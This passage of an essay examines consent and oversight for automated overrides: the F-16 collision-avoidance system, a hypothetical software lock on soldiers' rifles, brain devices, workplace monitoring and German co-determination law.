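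Engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory therefore built software that takes control of the aircraft. They had pilots dive towards the ground at many angles and found that pilots don't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to impact. They designed the software to take over only when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. Before that, two arrowheads converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds. The software then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

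Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who blacked out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed.

Pilots can override the system in flight or switch it off altogether. A conscious pilot can also pull up harder than the software does, as the first pilot it saved did. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli business gave the same totals as a minimum when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*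 (2026). Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy would begin fitting it to two of its jets.

Slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describe initial "fierce resistance" from pilots to the collision avoidance system, which the developers overcame partly by interviewing and surveying pilots and revising the design. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots knew what the system would do, and its manoeuvre was one they would have flown themselves.

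This is close to ideal consent. The pilot agrees to a single manoeuvre that lasts seconds, shares its purpose, and can cancel it. A commander may well expect everyone to leave the system on, so a pilot's choice is not entirely free, but few pilots would want to switch it off. The off switch matters partly because it forced the laboratory to build a system that pilots would choose to leave on, since they had switched off earlier warnings that annoyed them.

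One feature of the design that would be hard to copy in a rifle lock is the time limit. Pilots almost never choose to be within a second of hitting the ground, so an aircraft that close is good evidence that its pilot is unconscious, distracted or lost. The software can therefore intervene without judging whether the pilot has made a good decision. But a soldier may aim at someone in civilian clothes deliberately, and may be right to do so.

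The other is the order of priorities. The developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing a collision third. They would rather miss a few rescues than take control when the pilot doesn't need help. Pilots can reasonably accept that trade because they gain from being left alone and would suffer most from a missed rescue. With the lock, soldiers would gain from being left alone, but the missed rescues would harm civilians, who haven't been asked to accept the trade.

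The off switch is also harder to defend when another person relies on the system. Air Force Magazine described a related system, then in testing, for preventing collisions between aircraft during training. The two aircraft exchange signals to select an escape, and in one of the nine possible manoeuvres the software locks the controls until the danger has passed. If one pilot could override the selected escape, both might die. A pilot could still decide before take-off whether to fly with the system.

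When there are a few seconds to spare, pilots may do better if the software lets them choose whether to hand over tasks. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators on a simulated set of cockpit tasks. The aviators understood the situation better and relied on the automation more appropriately when they handed tasks over voluntarily than when the software imposed the handover. On-screen explanations of what the automation was doing, and why, increased their workload and did not significantly increase their trust.

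Vogl and colleagues recommend "autonomy-by-consent" because it improves performance, not out of respect for the pilot's wishes. Their results come from a simplified task, not from flying. Still, the results suggest that people need a simple choice at the time and the explanation beforehand, since a soldier whose rifle has just locked has no time to read it.

### Stopping unlawful fire

The lock differs most clearly from the collision system when Cole means to do wrong, for example if Cole, enraged by a friend's death, aims at an unarmed villager.

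There is a strong case that Cole's consent is irrelevant. Nobody has a right to shoot an unarmed villager, so stopping Cole takes away nothing Cole was entitled to. Hugh Thompson did not need Calley's permission to intervene at My Lai, and a bank does not need robbers' consent to lock its safe. Latheef and Henschke add that soldiers may have a duty to accept such limits. They argue that a soldier choosing between two equally effective weapons must use the one much less likely to kill civilians, even if they prefer the other. They apply the same reasoning to devices that improve moral decisions, but require more than a mere likelihood that a device works.

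Letting each soldier decide would also be self-defeating, because the soldiers most likely to decline the lock would include those most likely to need it.

One objection is that the lock goes on every soldier's rifle, though most soldiers will never try to murder anyone. They bear the risk that it will jam their weapon at the wrong moment, so they should have some say in whether to take that risk. The lock may also harm soldiers morally, because holding fire when the rifle won't work is not restraint, and a soldier who has never had to show restraint may be worse at it when the drone is out of range. Probasco and Jang describe a trade-off between making operations more effective and preserving soldiers' judgment, and they say it is unclear whether an AI enforcer would reduce harm to civilians.

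Advance consent is worth the most in a third case, that of mistakes. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Grimal and Pollard suggest that software might have detected the airliner's identification signal and blocked the missile. The crew did not want to kill civilians, so a block would have served their purpose, as the collision system serves the pilot's. A soldier who says "stop me if I've misread the target" is making a sensible request, and would probably still endorse it afterwards.

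So the lock doesn't need a would-be murderer's permission, and most soldiers would probably welcome help avoiding honest mistakes. The remaining disputes are about how often the lock would be wrong and who controls its rules.

Grimal and Pollard propose "robot rules of engagement", a series of checks that such a machine would run on every order. The software would first confirm that the order is genuine. It would then assess whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. Finally, it would compare the order with treaties and military manuals, and check for signs of motives such as revenge.

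If an order fails a check, the machine can respond in three ways. In "passive refusal" it reports the problem and lets the person give a similar order again. In "active refusal" it rejects the order but still accepts similar ones later. In "preventative refusal" it rejects the order and blocks similar orders in future.

These differences matter more for consent than the checks do. Under passive refusal, an officer who has seen something the software missed can repeat the order, much as a pilot can cancel the pull-up. Preventative refusal would have stopped Calley, but it leaves an officer no way to insist, even when the officer is right.

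The rules a machine enforces can also change. Grimal and Pollard say that some states may want to program machines to ensure that soldiers follow certain orders, and they describe how the US government under President George W. Bush tried to narrow the definition of torture. They argue that the software should give treaties priority over manuals, but the army that owns the machine would choose which rules to load. If Cole agrees to a lock that enforces the law of war, that agreement does not cover an update that makes the lock enforce whatever headquarters wants.

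### When the machine is wrong

Even accurate software would make many mistaken locks, because most soldiers rarely aim at people they may not shoot. Suppose the software is right 99% of the time, whether or not the target is lawful, and two of every 1,000 shots soldiers try to fire are unlawful. The lock would almost certainly stop both, but it would also stop about ten of the 998 lawful shots, so roughly five out of six locks would be mistakes. In a massacre like My Lai, where most of the shooting was unlawful, nearly every lock would be correct. But such massacres are rare, so soldiers would mostly know the lock from ordinary days, when most locks would be mistakes.

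Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal to the anti-stall systems that lower an airliner's nose when the pilot has raised it dangerously high. They acknowledge that a malfunction in one such system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max in 2019. The system had pushed down the noses of two airliners because of faulty sensor readings, and the crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manuals before the first crash, so the crew on that flight could not have agreed to it and did not know what was pushing the nose down. Auto GCAS, by contrast, completed 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure, according to Shapiro. A lock would need tests at least as demanding, and testers would find it harder to agree on what counts as a correct result.

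A system can also mislead people by not intervening. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who trust the collision system too much might fly more recklessly, although its designers expected it to prevent at most 98% of such crashes. Soldiers might similarly come to believe that a target must be lawful if the rifle fires.

It is hard to say who is responsible after an override. The fairest rule is probably to hold people responsible for what they could have prevented, so the answer depends on the case.

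| What happens | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|
| The rifle locks on an attacker and a comrade dies | The officials who approved the lock and its error rate, and the maker if it hid a fault |
| The software misses a civilian and Cole fires | Cole, as with any rifle, if Cole could have seen that the person was a civilian |
| Cole cancels a correct lock and kills a civilian | Cole |
| Cole could cancel a mistaken lock but doesn't, and a comrade dies | Mostly the officials, unless they gave Cole the time and training to recognise the mistake |

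Cole's consent makes little difference to these answers. By agreeing to carry the rifle, Cole may accept some risk of a mistaken lock, but that doesn't mean Cole chose the error rate. Officials might still be tempted to use the signed form to shift responsibility to Cole, as the Greek company did to its employees when it had them sign that their data were relevant to their jobs. Compensation is also a problem because, after *Feres*, American soldiers have little chance of suing the military over service-related injuries. The government could therefore impose the risk without facing most of the lawsuits that mistakes would otherwise bring.

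Punishment can also turn advice into an override. Grimal and Pollard imagine a pilot who ignores a machine's recommendation to take a shot, after which the battle is lost. They ask whether the pilot could face a court-martial, and whether the plane should then hold a higher rank than the pilot. They worry that such threats would leave people no freer to refuse than they are now. A pilot who agreed to fly with an adviser has not agreed to be punished for ignoring its advice. For the cancel button to give pilots a real choice, the army would have to promise not to punish reasonable uses of it, even those that turn out badly.

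### Overrides that nobody notices

An F-16 pilot sees the arrowheads and feels the aircraft pull up, and Cole knows when the rifle has locked, but some overrides may give no sign at all. In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Łukasz Kamienski, who studies security at Jagiellonian University in Poland, discusses devices that would detect states such as overload or anxiety and then stimulate the brain to correct them, below the level of the wearer's awareness. Kamienski compares this to an autocorrect that changes the meaning of a message before the writer notices.

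A soldier could give informed consent to wearing such a device and still, as Kamienski points out, not understand its influence from moment to moment. Withdrawing consent would be difficult too. Cole can take the device off, but can't object to a particular adjustment without knowing it has happened. If the device had calmed Cole just before a decision to fire, Cole might feel the decision was entirely Cole's own. Kamienski reports that some patients with electrodes implanted deep in the brain have said they felt "like a machine". That is distressing, but they at least know something has changed. A soldier who doesn't notice any change may accept blame for a decision the device helped to produce.

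Latheef and Henschke are more hopeful, arguing that a device that improves attention and memory may increase a person's ability to govern themselves, particularly under the stress of combat. Sleep also helps people choose better, and nobody thinks it overrides them. But people know when they have slept, and they usually feel the effect of coffee, whereas they may not notice what a device is doing to them.

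Designers could make a brain device more like the F-16's system by giving the wearer a signal whenever it acts, a record to read after the mission, and a switch that works immediately. The signal might distract a soldier at a bad moment, as on-screen explanations burdened the Army aviators, so the record may be more practical. Cole would see the record too late to change a shot, but could read it before agreeing to wear the device again.

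## What can justify monitoring when consent cannot?

People can't object to an adjustment they don't notice, and soldiers can't individually opt out of locks fitted to every rifle in their platoon. In such cases, an army or employer that wants monitoring or overrides needs a justification that doesn't depend on individual consent. It could argue that the system is necessary, that elected representatives have agreed to it, that people would accept it if they were free to choose, or that someone outside the institution has approved it.

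### Necessity and proportionality

*Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013) proposes nine conditions for enhancing soldiers with drugs, devices and other technology. It mainly covers interventions such as pills that keep pilots awake, but the conditions suit monitoring too. The table applies them to an order that Cole's platoon wear sleep rings.

| Condition | Cole's ring |
|---|---|
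| Legitimate military purpose | Keeping tired drivers off the night convoy qualifies. Finding out who drinks off duty may not |
| Necessity | No other method, such as guaranteeing drivers a night's sleep, offers a better balance of risks and benefits |
| Benefits outweigh risks | The score has to predict driving mistakes well enough to be worth the loss of privacy |
| Dignity | The sergeant doesn't read the scores out at breakfast |
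| Minimal burdens | Cole can take the ring off after the convoy season, and the army deletes the records |
| Consent | Desirable, but of limited use |
| Transparency | The army explains to soldiers and the public what the ring measures and why |
| Fair distribution | Officers who drive wear rings too |
| Accountable superiors | Someone disciplines a sergeant who misuses the scores |

Lin and colleagues write that consent in the military can't do the "heavy ethical and legal lifting" that people expect of it in civilian life, partly because a soldier's consent may never be free enough of outside pressure. They still see a strong argument for asking soldiers for consent before studies of exceptionally risky enhancements.

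Such conditions mainly help by protecting people who can't risk refusing. Corrin Kearney, the Domino's driver, might have accepted almost any app to keep the job. Under a necessity test, the store would still have to show that a public leaderboard prevents more crashes than telling each driver their score privately.

But the people who judge whether monitoring is necessary are usually the people who want it. Lin and colleagues quote Hilary Jaeger's warning that it is very easy to confuse "operational necessity" with "administrative convenience". Even people who judge sincerely disagree. Michael Russo, who wrote about drugs that improve soldiers' thinking, argued that giving troops appetite suppressants to avoid carrying meals would fail the test. Lin and colleagues replied that soldiers might be much better off, at least for a while, without the weight of their food.

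Proportionality is a harder problem because someone has to decide how bad each risk is. Lin and colleagues point out that some people mind a headache much more than others do. They saw no way to measure a risk from the individual soldier's point of view without, in effect, asking for consent, so they settled for an objective estimate. That is reasonable for heat stroke, which is bad for everybody, but it works badly for privacy. Many soldiers won't care who knows when they sleep, while Cole cares a great deal, so an estimate based on the typical soldier would give Cole's main objection very little weight.

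War can also make almost any burden look proportionate. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this but insist that the individual soldier's welfare still counts. Mehlman later proposed only three principles for military enhancement: proportionality, paternalism and fairness. Heward and Li criticised these same three principles for leaving too much to commanders.

### Agreement by elected representatives

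Employees at a German workplace can elect a works council to represent them. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with an impartial chair can make a ruling that replaces the council's agreement. So the council can delay a system and bargain over its design, but it can't block the system if the board sides with the employer.

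In *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2024), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) considered headsets that a clothing chain had introduced so that shop staff could talk to each other. At a store with more than 200 employees, managers and a few others had to wear them, and everyone else could choose. The system could not record speech. Staff took any headset from a shared pool each morning, and nobody noted who had which.

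The court still counted this as monitoring, because managers could listen to everyone at any time and recognise people by their voices. Employees couldn't avoid it by taking the headset off or turning the volume down, since a manager might conclude that they weren't working. The employer's intentions didn't matter, because the court treats technology as designed for monitoring if it can be used that way. By this standard, Burger King would probably need a German works council's agreement before using Patty to count how often employees say "please".

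The court was less concerned about group data, which count as monitoring only if the pressure on the group reaches its individual members. It did so in an earlier case about teams of six to eight people who shared piecework pay. A squad's average fatigue score might well meet that test, but a battalion's would not.

The store's council still lost. The chain used one system in every store and technicians in Dublin maintained it, so the right to agree belonged to the central works council, which represents employees across the company and had already made a deal in 2021. The Bundesarbeitsgericht had reasoned similarly about Microsoft Office 365 in *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022). Most AI monitoring will presumably run centrally too, so representatives may accept a device on behalf of wearers they have never met. Late objections also achieve less, because the court held in *Mitbestimmung*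 (2021) that a council can stop a breach of its rights but can't have the consequences undone.

Bitkom (2023), which represents Germany's digital industry, wants the councils to have a right to bargain only when employers actually use data for monitoring. Its complaint is understandable, because almost any office software can reveal something about its user, and bargaining over all of it takes time. But an employer that already holds the data can decide to monitor with them later, when employees depend on the system and have less power to object.

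Representatives can turn down a proposal without revealing which of their colleagues objected, so the sergeant would have no names to list. They can also bargain over who sees the scores and for how long, whereas Cole can only accept or decline. But Cole can't veto what they agree to, and a council might trade sleep data for a pay rise that most employees want more than privacy. Such trade-offs are acceptable for settling shift times, but they are a reason to exclude some practices, such as reading employees' emotions, from bargaining altogether.

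Armed forces often forbid unions, and US law has banned military unions since 1978. Germany allows soldiers' unions, and its soldiers also elect representatives within their units. A government bill before parliament in 2016 gave these representatives a say over technology designed to monitor soldiers. It also protected them from being transferred against their will unless service reasons made it unavoidable, so they could disagree with a commander more safely than a private could. The Bundestag passed the bill that June with some changes, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung soldatenbeteiligungs- und personalvertretungsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2016).

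The bill gave soldiers much less power than a works council has. It exempted technology used for training, which would probably include a heat sensor for recruits. If a commander and a representative couldn't agree about other monitoring, the dispute went to the next superior and then to a committee of a military judge, two superiors and two representatives. The committee could settle disputes about working hours by majority vote, but it could only make recommendations about monitoring, which the head of the service could reject.

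Still, a commander who has to explain a monitoring system to a judge and the head of the service will probably think harder about it. The US military could adopt something similar without allowing unions, by having enlisted soldiers elect a panel to review each system before the services buy it. Commanders might object that equipment can't wait for a panel's review in wartime, but the German bill let superiors act provisionally in urgent cases, and armies usually spend years testing such systems before issuing them.

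### What people would have said

An institution that hasn't asked people for consent can still claim that they would have agreed. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and in medicine it is often persuasive. A surgeon who finds an unconscious person bleeding in the street can assume that the person wants to live. Even so, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (2011) normally requires a doctor with no part in the study to confirm the emergency in writing before a researcher uses an experimental drug on a dying patient who can't communicate.

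Some philosophers apply the idea to whole societies. Immanuel Kant thought a law could be just if a whole people could have agreed to it, and John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be Cole, a comrade or a villager would probably want the rifles to have some safeguard for the villager.

When an institution answers on everyone's behalf, it tends to give the answer it needs. Enrique Mendez, for example, told the FDA that the tablets against nerve gas were in every threatened soldier's interest, though some with asthma or ulcers might have disagreed. British commanders did ask their troops about the anthrax vaccine, and many refused it.

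The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If the claim that people would agree is a prediction of what Cole would say, it needs evidence, and the best way to get it is to ask Cole, who can answer. If the claim means that Cole ought to agree because the lock is reasonable, it is an argument about necessity and fairness, and officials should make it openly.

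Hypothetical consent is therefore most useful when people can't answer and others in the same position have shown what they want. The F-16's collision avoidance system meets both conditions, because it mostly rescues pilots who are unconscious or distracted, and pilots who can switch it off leave it on.

### Approval by an outsider

An outsider can weigh a commander's reasons without depending on the commander for promotion, and can refuse without seeming disloyal. Lin and colleagues suggest a panel of experts in law and bioethics with security clearances, similar to the committee that advised the US National Institutes of Health on genetic engineering. The panel would approve experiments with enhancements and, "if military necessity permits", their use in the field. This is a large exception, because the military would presumably decide when necessity ruled out the panel's review. At work,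 a judge can be the outsider. In California, for example, an employer needs a court order to record staff in changing rooms.

An outsider may be independent but not very accountable, or the reverse. The FDA's commissioner, who used to decide on drug waivers, had no part in running the war but did not answer to voters. The president has had that power since 1998, as the FDA noted in its later rule. The president answers to voters but also commands the armed forces and will often want what the generals want. The present arrangement for drugs partly solves this problem by having the FDA judge the evidence and the president take responsibility for the decision.

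### Locking Cole's rifle

The same division of work could apply to the imaginary lock on Cole's rifle.

The defense secretary would have to request the lock personally, and the president would have to approve it in writing, for one military operation and no more than a year. No agency reviews weapons software the way the FDA reviews drugs, so Congress would have to create or choose one outside the Defense Department. The president could not sign until that agency had tested the lock and reported its error rates. A review board would also examine the plan. Like the board for drugs, it would need at least three members from outside the government. One member should have recently carried a rifle in combat, and another should speak for civilians in war zones.

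Under *Title 10*, the part of US law that governs the armed forces, a president who waives consent to a drug need only find that asking for it is not in the interests of national security. That is too vague for a lock. Before approving one, the president should have to find that:

- soldiers' fire poses a serious risk to civilians in this operation, and the lock would reduce it;
- no milder measure, such as a warning in the rifle's sight or a lock that soldiers can cancel, would do nearly as well;
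- the protection for civilians justifies the danger to soldiers from mistaken locks;
- letting soldiers decline the lock would defeat its purpose.

Comparing the lock with milder measures could change the decision. At the error rate assumed earlier, the lock would stop two unlawful shots and about ten lawful ones in every 1,000 attempted. If soldiers could cancel it, and they cancelled nine of the ten mistaken locks and one of the two correct ones, it would stop one unlawful shot and one lawful shot. Making the lock impossible to cancel would therefore prevent one more unlawful shot but also block nine more lawful ones, each of which might have saved a soldier or a civilian. The president would have to justify that trade-off with figures from tests.

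The president should also admit that the lock is mainly for other people's benefit. Mendez could at least argue that the tablets were good for the soldiers who took them, but the lock may put Cole in more danger.

Before carrying the rifle, each soldier would get time to practise with it and a written sheet explaining what the lock blocks, how often it was wrong in tests, what to do when it engages, and who can read its records. The sheet would also say that the lock is compulsory. The briefing officer, not the soldier, would sign the sheet to confirm that the army had given the briefing. The army would have a good reason to keep some details secret, because enemies who knew how the software recognised civilians could dress to fool it, but soldiers would still have to know how often the lock fails.

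The log would include every shot, lock and cancellation, with the time, the software version and what the drone saw. It would leave out everything else a soldier looked at through the sight, because recording that would make the lock a monitoring system as well. Commanders could not use the log in evaluations. Investigators could read it with a military judge's approval, since a correct lock may be evidence of an attempted murder. The sheet would have to warn soldiers of this. The army would also record who carried which rifle.

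After a drug waiver, the Pentagon's inspector general and the FDA help check whether the military keeps to the conditions. The new agency would take the FDA's place, and soldiers, bereaved families and local civilians could report harm to it directly. The agency would suspend the lock if mistakes clearly exceeded the rate the president had approved. Any change to what the lock blocks would need fresh approval, as a new use of a drug does. Congress would also have to provide compensation, because soldiers can rarely sue.

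This arrangement could still fail. Under Clinton's executive order, a defense secretary who finds it highly impracticable to certify that the drug conditions are met can explain which ones are not and request a waiver on national security grounds alone. A rule for the lock should not include that exception, though a government at war might add it. A president in Washington also cannot know that the man on the roof is holding a detonator. Outside approval can settle whether rifles should have locks, but Cole needs a cancel button to correct a particular mistake.

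### The last check

The most serious objection to all of these alternatives is that even imperfect requests for consent give subordinates their last check on their superiors. An institution can learn things from refusals that may be unwelcome. If British commanders had ordered everyone to take the anthrax vaccine, they might never have learned how many soldiers distrusted their account of it. An institution that has to ask for consent also has to explain what it is asking for. In the Gulf War, when the US military no longer had to ask troops for consent to take the tablets, it left many of them uninformed.

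But the botulism vaccine was officially voluntary in the same war, and most of the recipients whom Senate staff interviewed said they were told they couldn't refuse, so official consent didn't protect them.

A signature can even make things worse by shifting blame to the person who signs. Lin and colleagues describe a form that US Navy pilots had to sign before taking Dexedrine, an amphetamine, to stay awake on long missions. Under the form, taking the drug was voluntary and nobody would punish pilots for declining, but a commander might decide that a pilot who declined was unfit to fly the mission. Lin and colleagues find it hard to imagine a pilot refusing on those terms. If a pilot on amphetamines then made a fatal mistake, the Navy could point to the pilot's signed consent.

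US rules for research on drugs and medical devices address this danger by forbidding consent forms that release, or appear to release, a researcher or institution from liability for negligence. An employer's form for a fatigue sensor would usually fall outside those rules, so a company could present the signature as proof that an exhausted driver had accepted the risk.

This reply supports dropping the consent signature only where the institution can't accept a refusal. A commander who finds consent tiresome could easily abuse this exception by declaring every refusal unacceptable. The drug rules address this by making the defense secretary document the danger of letting people decline, and monitoring needs a similar rule. The botulism vaccine became voluntary once supplies ran short, which suggests that the military could accept refusals after all.

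People who can't refuse also need another way to object. Soldiers with locked rifles could send objections to the outside agency without their commanders finding out. The objections wouldn't unlock the rifles, but the president, who could unlock them, would have to read a summary of the objections before renewing the lock for another year.
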